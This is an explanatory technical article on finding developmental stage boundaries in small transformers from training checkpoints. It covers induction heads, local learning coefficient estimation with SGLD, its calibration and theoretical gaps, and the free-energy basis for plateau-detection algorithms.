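# Locating developmental stage boundaries from training checkpoints

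## Checkpoints, developmental stages and the two models most studied

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. Most research on the inner workings of networks studies them after training. A smaller group of researchers studies whether training itself falls into distinct periods, much as embryologists divide an animal's growth into stages. If it does, researchers have to decide where each period ends. Most of the detailed evidence on where these boundaries lie comes from two small networks that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained and examined at many points during training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

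### Training, checkpoints and function space

At each training step, the program draws a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how badly the network predicts them) and shifts every parameter slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.69 nats when that probability is one half, and about 4.6 nats when it is one in a hundred.

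A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can study a finished run with measurements that nobody had planned. They cannot recover what happened between two neighboring checkpoints, so the spacing limits how precisely they can date any change.

Each checkpoint is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. Distances in this space can be misleading because swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Researchers therefore also place models in function space, where a model's position is determined by its outputs. The full function space has infinitely many dimensions because a network accepts infinitely many inputs. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, an earlier version of the same study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024)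 used a finite approximation. They chose a fixed set of n inputs, recorded the m numbers that the model outputs on each, and so described every checkpoint by a list of m × n numbers.

### Stages, boundaries and the loss curve

A stage is a stretch of training in which one kind of change is thought to dominate. A boundary is the training step at which one stage is said to end and the next to begin. The earlier version of the study calls it a milestone. Both definitions leave room for judgment, because parameters change at every step, several kinds of change can happen at once, and a boundary marks a single step in what may be a gradual transition.

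The loss curve, which plots loss against training steps, sometimes has a visible drop or bump that may mark a stage boundary. For most of training it is smooth, but *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) explains how a smooth curve can conceal abrupt events. The loss is an average over many examples, and sudden drops at different times can add up to what looks like a steady decline. Suppose a network acquires a hundred skills in back-to-back bursts of 100 steps, and each burst takes 0.01 off the average loss. The average then falls by 1 over 10,000 steps in nearly a straight line, although the network acquired every skill suddenly.

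An average over tokens can also understate how much a model's predictions changed, because improvements on some tokens offset declines on others. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared language models before and after an abrupt change in training, using the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The later models were better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had already occurred in the passage, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

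Other changes barely affect the loss. In the smaller of the two networks that Hoogland and colleagues trained, test loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) fell by 2.21 between steps 1,000 and 40,000, but by only about 0.12 over the next 280,000 steps. During those later steps, a large fraction of the weights in the network's final normalization layer, which rescales its internal signals, went to zero, and the network became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

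A smooth loss curve may hide developmental stages or reflect gradual learning, and the loss alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

### In-context learning and the induction circuit

The best-documented abrupt change in language-model training concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task using material in its input, without any change to its parameters. The term often refers to picking up a task, such as translation, from a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it more broadly, as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. A more negative result means the model gains more from the extra context.

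Part of this ability comes from a mechanism that researchers have taken apart in small models. Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer processes its input in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The induction circuit is a pair of such heads in different layers. Take a text in which the invented name "Marlo Quill" has appeared once, and which has now reached the word "Marlo" again (treating each word as one token):

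1. When the model processed "Quill" the first time, a previous-token head in the first layer looked one position back and added to the internal record for "Quill" the information that "Marlo" came just before it.
2. At the second "Marlo", an induction head in the second layer searches the earlier positions for a record of that kind and finds the one at "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

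The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. A model that uses only bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another in that data, could not predict the unseen pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make that token more likely.

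The circuit's parts also have to form in order, because an induction head searches records that a previous-token head supplies. A standard single-layer transformer cannot form the circuit. These constraints make it a convenient test case, since an analyst knows roughly what should appear and which part has to come first.

### The two test models

The first network is a two-layer language model whose layers contain only attention. Most transformers alternate attention with small networks called MLPs, which process each position separately. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier researchers had worked out how induction heads operate in it. They trained it for about 5 billion tokens on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The second network, the regression transformer, is much smaller, includes MLPs, and learns from synthetic numbers instead of text.

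| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Layers | 2, attention only | 2, attention and MLP |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 8 number problems |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Sequences per step | 100 | 256 |
| Learning rate | constant | rises for half the run, then falls |
| Checkpoints | 5,000, one every 10 steps | 190, of which 100 evenly and 90 logarithmically spaced |

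The regression task works as follows. For each training sequence the researchers draw a hidden vector t of D = 4 numbers from a standard normal distribution, t ~ N(0, I). They then draw K = 8 input vectors x₁, …, x₈ from the same distribution, and generate an answer for each:

yₖ = t · xₖ + noise, with noise ~ N(0, σ²) and σ² = 0.125.

The network receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and at each xₖ it outputs a prediction ŷₖ before it sees yₖ. Its loss is the average of (ŷₖ − yₖ)² over the eight positions. The vector t is new in every sequence, so the network cannot store it in its parameters and has to infer it from the pairs it has seen so far, which makes the task a clean example of in-context learning.

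This task is useful because theory gives the best possible predictions, which are not known for natural text. Without examples, the best guess is always 0, because t is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, and the expected squared error is D + σ² = 4.125. With examples, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, a standard statistical formula, and no method can reduce the expected error below the noise level of 0.125. An analyst can therefore check whether the network has reached the context-free optimum or is approaching the in-context one.

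The learning rate, a setting that affects the size of each parameter update, stayed constant for the language model but rose until step 250,000 and then fell for the regression transformer. Changing the learning rate can by itself alter the course of training, so a late boundary in the regression run could be due to these changes, whereas the language model's boundaries could not.

Both networks are far smaller than commercial language models. Researchers still use small models of this type because they can inspect every head, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) again studied a two-layer attention-only transformer in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. However, a larger model may not go through the same stages, and Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as two case studies.

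### Where the idea comes from

The image behind this research comes from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in the 1950s pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys and ridges. *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics* describes the valleys as the normal paths of development, each ending in a type of cell, and the ridges as what keeps the paths apart. Steep slopes represent the tendency of a disturbed cell to return to its usual course. *Theory of cell fate* expresses the picture mathematically, with a function V(x) that gives the height of the landscape at each state x. The cell moves downhill along the gradient of V. Training has a similar form, with the loss as the height and the parameters as the position. One difference is that each cell fate is a resting point of the landscape, while a network in the middle of training may not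 be at rest.

Psychologists tried to test the idea of developmental stages well before deep learning. Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in discontinuous stages, and Van Der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development*, drew criteria for such jumps from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden transitions in smoothly changing systems. These criteria include a spurt in performance and a split of test scores into two separate clusters. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests of this kind to neural networks of the period. They repeated earlier simulations in which a network learned to solve balance-scale problems, a standard exercise in child psychology, and found no evidence of stage transitions. Hoogland and colleagues cite this work to show how old the idea is.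 It is also a useful precedent because its tests allowed for the possibility that there were no stages.

Olsson and colleagues contributed much to the modern revival by analyzing 34 transformers throughout training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before that window, a model's loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump.

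Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for each of the larger models. They noted that some broader change, such as layers first starting to work together, might have produced both effects. They therefore also altered the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token directly, which makes induction possible without a second layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. This is good evidence, at least for small models, that the timing of the change depends on when the circuit can form.

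The timing differs between set-ups. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the induction circuit was in place by about step 17,000, or some 1.7 billion tokens, earlier than the window Olsson and colleagues saw. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Studies differ in input length and many other settings, so a boundary given in steps or tokens describes only one training run.

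In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues turned these observations into a research program. They proposed to understand a trained network through the sequence of transitions that formed it, partly in the hope of telling safety researchers when and where to look for dangerous structure. They also described how the program could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent to sort. Single transitions might involve most of the network, or the structures they produce might not together explain the whole network. They conceded that "phase transition", a term from physics, has an unclear meaning for a single training run. "Stage" is a safer term because it does not imply that the change is sudden.

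The research program is still active. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) extends the biological comparison by charting how a language model's "body plan" forms, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats developmental interpretability as a complement to the study of finished models.

Researchers now locate boundaries with three kinds of methods. Learning-coefficient methods estimate, at each checkpoint, how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero. Boundaries are placed where this estimate levels off over training. Essential dynamics compresses a model's outputs across checkpoints into a curve in a few dimensions, and researchers look for boundaries in the curve's shape. It builds on a plot of training trajectories by Olsson and colleagues. Probes track one chosen behavior or internal structure across checkpoints,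 such as the strength of an induction head.

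## Estimating the local learning coefficient at each checkpoint

Learning-coefficient methods rely on estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC), so errors in the estimates can cause errors in the stage boundaries. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same outputs. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and proposed a practical way to estimate it.

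### Definition by volume

Take a local minimum w* of the population loss ℓ, which is the loss averaged over all possible data, and a small ball around w* that contains no point with lower loss. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is at most ℓ(w*) + ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to the law

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The factor c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out, so halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly and the landscape is more degenerate.

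Three losses with three parameters each, all with their minimum at the origin, show how the exponent arises:

- **a₁w₁² + a₂w₂² + a₃w₃², with all three factors positive.** The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(ε/a₁), √(ε/a₂) and √(ε/a₃). Its volume is proportional to ε^(3/2), so λ = 3/2.
- **w₁² + w₂².** The loss does not depend on w₃. The region has a half-width of √ε in two directions and extends to the edge of the ball in the third. Its volume is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.
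- **w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴.** The half-widths are of order ε^(1/2), ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). Their product is ε, so again λ = 1.

In sums like these, a quadratic coordinate contributes 1/2 to the LLC, a quartic one 1/4 and an unused one nothing. If the loss is quadratic in all d parameters, the LLC is d/2, its largest possible value. The LLC is therefore something like half an effective parameter count, although the last two examples show that one unused coordinate lowers it as much as two quartic ones. The counting rule fails when coordinates are multiplied, as in w₁²w₂⁴, where the LLC is 1/4.

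The first example also shows why the LLC does not measure curvature. Doubling a₁, a₂ and a₃ makes the valley steeper and the low-loss region smaller at every ε, but changes only the constant c. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Conventional measures of flatness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the origin, the Hessian is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

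Because λ depends only on the limit of small ε, it also stays the same under a change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues proved this for any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss. In many networks, for instance, scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down by the same factor has no effect on the outputs. This rescaling changes the curvature but not the LLC.

### From volume to average loss

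Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless in a space with millions of dimensions, so the estimator uses an average loss instead. Suppose an analyst draws parameters near w* at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss), where the excess loss is ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*). Here n is the number of data points and β is an inverse temperature. The larger their product, the more strongly the draws favor low loss. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss of these draws follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ:

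λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*)).

The hat marks an estimate, and ℓₙ is the loss on the n available data points. Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from Watanabe's free energy formula, which requires β = 1/log n.

The draws also have to stay near w*, so the analyst samples from a localized posterior, a probability distribution that penalizes distance from the checkpoint:

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }.

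The number γ is the localization strength. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces approximate samples from this distribution by repeating a step that resembles ordinary training with added noise:

Δw = −(η/2) [ nβ ∇ℓₘ(w) + γ (w − w*) ] + N(0, η).

Here ℓₘ is the loss on a random batch of m examples and η is the step size. The first term in the brackets moves the parameters toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the last term adds independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every parameter. Hoogland and colleagues print the step without the minus sign and with γ/2 in place of γ. The version above follows Lau and colleagues and matches the localized posterior. If the code behind the published curves used γ/2, the effective localization was half as strong as reported.

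For one checkpoint, the whole procedure is:

1. Record the checkpoint's loss.
2. Start several independent chains at the checkpoint and run the SGLD step hundreds or thousands of times in each.
3. Discard the first part of each chain, called the burn-in, if the chains need time to settle. Average the remaining batch losses over all chains.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

For the language model, nβ was 21.7. If the sampled parameters' average loss is 1.2 nats above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 21.7 × 1.2, or about 26.

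An excess loss of 1.2 nats is large, since the language model's test loss fell by about the same amount, 1.22 nats, between steps 900 and 6,500. The local learning coefficient is defined in the limit where the excess loss goes to zero, but an estimate of 26 at this setting describes the loss landscape more than a nat above the checkpoint.

The theoretical temperature would keep the samples much closer to the minimum. For the regression transformer, with 2²⁰ data points, it gives nβ ≈ 75,600, but Hoogland and colleagues used 66.7 because a large nβ requires a tiny step size. At that step size the gradient overwhelms the noise, and the sampler needs larger batches and longer chains. They propose using m/log m instead, where m is the batch size. For batches of 100, this gives the 21.7 used for the language model. For the regression transformer's batches of 1,024 it would give 148, so they must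 have chosen 66.7 partly by calibration. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also reports that SGLD behaves better away from the theoretical temperature.

A one-parameter example shows what the practical settings cost. If the loss is ½hw², with curvature h, the localized posterior is Gaussian and the estimate works out exactly as

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

The true LLC is 1/2 for every positive curvature h, but the estimate depends partly on h. It approaches 1/2 only when h is much larger than γ/nβ, which is about 4.6 with the language model's settings and 0.2 with the regression transformer's. A direction with curvature much smaller than γ/nβ adds almost nothing to the estimate.

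For this reason the absolute values mean little. The language model's estimates rise by about 58 over the run, while d/2 for this network is about 1.7 million. Much of that gap may be real degeneracy, but some of it reflects the settings. Analysts compare estimates with one another, which is fair only if they used the same settings for all of them.

### Settings, cost and calibration

Hoogland and colleagues used these settings for the two networks:

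| | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 | 10 |
| Sampling steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 |
| Burn-in steps | none reported | 1,000 |
| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Localization strength γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |
| Cost per training run | about 200 GPU-hours | up to 72 CPU-hours |

A sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step. The language model needs 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, or 20 million for all 5,000 checkpoints, which is 400 times the number of steps in its training run. The regression transformer has only 190 checkpoints, and its 9.5 million sampling steps are 19 times its number of training steps. Using fewer chains greatly reduces the computation, which fell to about 2 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for repeat runs of the language model. The researchers expect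 the number of samples to stay between a hundred and ten thousand whatever the model's size, so the computation per estimate would grow only as much as the computation per training step.

Calibration means finding a step size, inverse temperature β and localization strength γ at which the chains stabilize. The step size should be large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain, but small enough to avoid numerical problems. γ should be as small as possible without letting the chains escape to parameters with lower loss, and β should be as large as possible up to 1/log n. Hoogland and colleagues searched a grid of settings at the end of training, then checked their choice at some earlier checkpoints, since settings that work at the end can fail earlier. They found that batch size had little effect within the range they tried, and that dataset size had little effect above a threshold.

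The main diagnostic is a trace, a plot of the running estimate against the number of sampling steps. It can reveal three kinds of failure:

- **Divergence.** The gradient term is too large for the step size, and the estimate explodes.
- **Non-convergence.** The step size is too small, so the trace is still climbing when the chain ends. The estimate comes out too low.
- **Negative estimates.** The localization is too weak, and the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. A true LLC is always positive, so a negative value is plainly wrong. A chain that escapes only part of the way is harder to catch, because it lowers the estimate without turning it negative.

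Smaller steps or shorter chains reduce the risk of escape, but the sampler then explores too little. A larger γ holds the chain in place, but Lau and colleagues warn that it can drown out the signal from the loss. For problematic chains, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, along with smaller steps and longer chains. No value of γ is standard, even for closely related models. The language model's γ of 100 is far above the recommended range, although Lau and colleagues used the same value in their test on this architecture. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a later study of the regression task, uses a γ of only 0.01, with 8 chains of 4,000 steps, which takes about one TPU-hour per training run.

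### One random seed for every checkpoint

Finite chains also leave random error in each estimate. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimation for the regression transformer with different random numbers, the standard deviation of the results, averaged over training, was about 4.2.

Resetting the random seed before each checkpoint can reduce the effect of sampling error on the curve. The chains at every checkpoint then receive the same batches in the same order and the same sequence of noise. Estimates at neighboring checkpoints therefore tend to be off in the same direction, and much of the error cancels when an analyst compares them. If two estimates each have an error with standard deviation s, and the errors have correlation r, the difference between the estimates has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). For s = 4.2, this is 5.9 when the errors are independent but only 1.9 when their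 correlation is 0.9.

Using the same seed at every checkpoint makes the curve smoother, so changes of slope are easier to see. It does not make the individual estimates more accurate, because an error common to all checkpoints moves the whole curve up or down. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence of precision, which an analyst can judge only by repeating the estimation with other seeds. In Hoogland and colleagues' comparison, fixed and varying seeds gave curves of the same overall shape that differed noticeably only toward the end of training.

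### Tests against known values

Researchers know the exact LLC for very few kinds of network, and most tests use one of them, the deep linear network. It multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the multi-layer version has a highly degenerate loss landscape. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives the network's learning coefficient.

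Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 such networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Their estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at parameters they had constructed to be optimal and at parameters found by ordinary training. In a small nonlinear network, they compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects for numerical errors. The two samplers' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

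Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all optimal parameters, but in the main test the researchers measured randomly chosen ones, whose true LLC could be higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) avoided this problem by constructing parameters whose exact LLC they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate optimal points of their network and others were more typical. Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared five samplers.

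Plain SGLD, the sampler used to find the stage boundaries of the two transformers, did not perform especially well. In networks of about 10 million parameters, its average error was close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. In much smaller networks, it was accurate at typical points but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. Comparing checkpoints does not cancel this bias. If it also occurs in transformers, SGLD would exaggerate a real fall in the LLC, distorting the height of the curve more than the timing of its turns.

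Two variants of SGLD that adapt the step size to each parameter gave the best results in the larger networks. They stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly, which matters most for a curve over training. At typical points in the small networks, however, their estimates were too high, and the researchers could not explain why. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried one variant, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, on individual attention heads of a four-layer transformer. The true values there are unknown, but the variant gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the variant failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

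A smaller test points to the same kind of error. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the LLC of two-matrix linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of width r. The theoretical LLC is 100r − 0.5r², while the curve fitted to the estimates has leading terms 87.3r − 0.43r². The fitted curve has the right shape, but its values are roughly 13 percent too low.

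For polynomials of degree up to 1,000, the estimates also fell below the theoretical value of about half the degree. A likely explanation is that high powers of a number smaller than 1 are tiny, so their coefficients barely affect the loss. The sampler then treats these coefficients as unused, as in the one-parameter example above. Lakkapragada suggests instead that limiting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but this cannot be right, since two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

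The deep linear networks are also an easier case than a transformer. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters. This rule fails for the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, which has three such directions but an LLC of 1 rather than 3/2. The sampler settings also differed greatly from those used on the language model. For the larger networks, both groups ran chains of 50,000 steps with γ = 1 and the theoretical temperature, which gives nβ ≈ 72,000 for a million data points. Their results are good evidence that SGLD can recover an LLC, but only weak evidence that it will do so in 200 steps at nβ = 21.7.

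Theory does not fully justify the estimator. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this condition, and they describe the sampler's success as an open problem. The localization replaces the ball in the definition with a Gaussian penalty, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this leaves the exponent unchanged.

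### Checkpoints that are not minima

The largest theoretical problem is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one. If the loss gradient at the checkpoint is nonzero, any ball around it contains points with lower loss. The volume V(ε) then does not shrink to zero with ε, and the exponent no longer measures degeneracy, although the estimator still returns a number.

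The slope's effect on that number depends on γ. Along a direction in which the loss falls at a constant rate g, the samples drift downhill until the localization balances the gradient, which lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. With the language model's settings, a total gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by about 4.7. With γ = 1 instead, the same gradient would lower it by about 471, and the result would almost certainly be negative.

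Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and defend the method on empirical grounds. They point out that Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate at trained parameters, which need not be exact minima. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who obtained sensible estimates throughout the training of toy models. In their own runs, Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable at all checkpoints once the localization was strong enough.

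The first argument covers only the end of training, because the linear networks had trained for 50,000 steps before the measurement. The argument from stability is even weaker, since a strong enough γ would stabilize almost any measurement. When γ dominates, the samples form a Gaussian cloud of fixed size around the checkpoint. The estimate then approaches nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian, which is the kind of curvature measure the LLC was meant to improve on.

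Some evidence suggests that this did not happen in the regression transformer. From about step 20,000, its LLC estimate kept rising for a while as the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues fell, so the estimate cannot have been a rescaled trace. Hoogland and colleagues do not report this comparison for the language model, where the localization was much stronger relative to nβ.

The loss function also departs from the theory, though less seriously. The theory assumes independent observations, but a transformer's loss adds up predictions from overlapping stretches of the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues repeated some estimates for the regression transformer with a loss that meets the assumption. The order of the checkpoints stayed the same, and only the final checkpoint's estimate differed clearly.

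No one has explained why the estimates look sensible away from minima. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that a network in training may be close to a slowly moving equilibrium. If so, the estimator would measure the LLC of some other landscape, in which the current checkpoint is a critical point. They do not say what that landscape is, and leave the question to future work.

Another option is to measure a different quantity. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the "ad-hoc localizing term" and the many passes through the data that SGLD needs to settle. It instead estimates the volume of nearby parameters whose outputs stay close to the network's own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative, so every checkpoint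 is a minimum by construction. The volume describes how far the parameters can move before the network's behavior changes, whether or not its loss gets worse. It therefore replaces the LLC and does not explain the existing curves.

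## Turning the learning-coefficient curve into stage boundaries

An analyst with one estimate per checkpoint can plot the LLC against training time. For the language model, the curve mostly rises, but it slows in some places and briefly falls in one. Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the curve levels off. They take this idea from Bayesian statistics, where theory links jumps in the LLC to sudden shifts from one solution to another.

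### Free energy and the critical sample size

Bayesian inference does not pick a single set of parameters. It starts with a prior distribution φ(w) over all of them, and after n data points it gives each w a posterior probability proportional to exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w). The local free energy of a region W is minus the logarithm of that quantity summed over the region:

Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W.

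The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. For a region around a local minimum w*, Watanabe's free energy formula gives the approximation

Fₙ(W) ≈ nℓₙ(w*) + λ log n,

which leaves out a constant and terms that grow more slowly than log n. Logarithms here are natural.

The second term follows from the volume law that defines the LLC. Parameters with an excess loss well above 1/n add almost nothing to the integral, because exp(−n × excess loss) is tiny for them. The volume of the remaining parameters is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n. A higher LLC therefore makes the integral smaller, because fewer of the nearby parameters fit the data about as well as w* does.

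The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only logarithmically. With little data, the posterior can favor a degenerate region despite its higher loss, and with enough data the region with the lower loss wins. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A's, but an LLC 5 higher. The two regions tie when

0.01 n = 5 log n, or n / log n = 500,

which gives n ≈ 4,170. At 1,000 data points, B's better fit is worth 10 units of free energy and its higher LLC costs 34.5, so A holds nearly all of the probability. At 10,000, the fit is worth 100 and the LLC costs 46, so B does. The change is fairly abrupt. Around the tie, about 520 additional data points are enough to turn odds of ten to one for A into odds of ten to one for B.

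Watanabe's theory describes learning as a series of such shifts, called the singular learning process. In the standard case, each shift lowers the loss and raises the LLC. If training worked the same way, an LLC curve would look like a staircase, with a flat stretch for each region and a jump between regions.

### Evidence from a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for this pattern in a network with 18 parameters. The network squeezes six input numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six:

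f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six numbers called biases. In each example, only one of the six inputs is nonzero. Each column of W has two entries, so we can draw it as an arrow in the plane, one for each input.

The loss provably has critical points, where its gradient is zero, when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. Some of these have an LLC that can be calculated exactly. A hexagon uses all six arrows and fixes every parameter except for a rotation of the whole figure, so its LLC is (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5. A pentagon also leaves the sixth arrow and its bias free to vary within limits, which frees three more parameters and lowers the LLC to 7. The hexagon has a higher LLC but a lower loss (0.04819, compared with 0.06874 for the pentagon), so the posterior should move from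 pentagons to hexagons as the data increase.

To predict when, Chen and colleagues kept the constant term that the short formula leaves out. Their prior favors small parameters, and the hexagon's are larger, which costs it another 2.75 units of free energy. The tie is then at

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

or n = 601. Without the constant it would be at about 445, so the omitted terms are far from negligible at this scale. The researchers then drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets for each sample size. The shift from pentagons to hexagons came between 600 and 700 data points, which is good evidence for the free energy formula in this network. They put less weight on the results below 400 data points, where their method of classifying the samples became unreliable.

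A second group of experiments used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 training examples. Each of the 30 runs started near a square so that it would pass through critical points with a high loss. Fewer than a third moved from one critical point to another. In those that did, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". In another 400 runs, which started from posterior samples, the loss also settled at the values of known critical points, and those with a lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

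However, the move from pentagon to hexagon, which the posterior samples had confirmed, never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues accept that Bayesian transitions and training transitions need not be related. Two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them, which can stop SGD but doesn't affect which region has more posterior probability. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. Free energy calculations suggested a counterpart for six of the eight different transitions that SGD produced and were inconclusive for the other two.

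### From Bayesian inference to gradient training

For transformers, the step from Bayesian inference to gradient training is only an analogy. A posterior covers all parameters at once and changes as data accumulate, whereas SGD moves a single point in small steps and cannot jump to a distant region when that region's free energy becomes lower. The number of training steps is also not a sample size. Hoogland and colleagues write that the general connection "remains to be understood". In the earlier version of their study, they admitted that the method went beyond what the theory justified, but defended it because the resulting stages made sense when they examined the networks by other means.

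The toy network spends most of its training on plateaus, whereas the transformers change nearly continuously, with only short plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger networks to change gradually but settle briefly between changes, so they treat the long stretches of change as stages and the short plateaus as boundaries.

It is not clear what happens during a pause. In the toy network, the LLC and the loss both level off because training has reached a critical point of the loss. The language model's loss has no clear plateaus, so the network is probably not near a critical point of the full loss when its LLC curve flattens. The working hypothesis in the earlier version of the study is that part of the network has reached a critical point for part of the data while the rest continues to learn. The toy experiments cannot test this. They also cannot show whether the LLC reveals boundaries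 that are not visible in the loss, because every transition in them was visible there.

### How the algorithm finds plateaus

The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at every checkpoint.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This is a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points.
3. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to log t, where t is the training step.
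4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero.
5. Mark another wherever the absolute slope has a local minimum that lies below a chosen tolerance.

The slope with respect to log t equals t times the slope per step, so a rise of 0.001 per step counts as a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. Hoogland and colleagues use the logarithm because the LLC changes less and less per step as training continues, and without this correction much of late training could look like a plateau. The correction affects which shallow slopes fall below the tolerance, but not where the slope of a given smooth curve crosses zero, since t is always positive.

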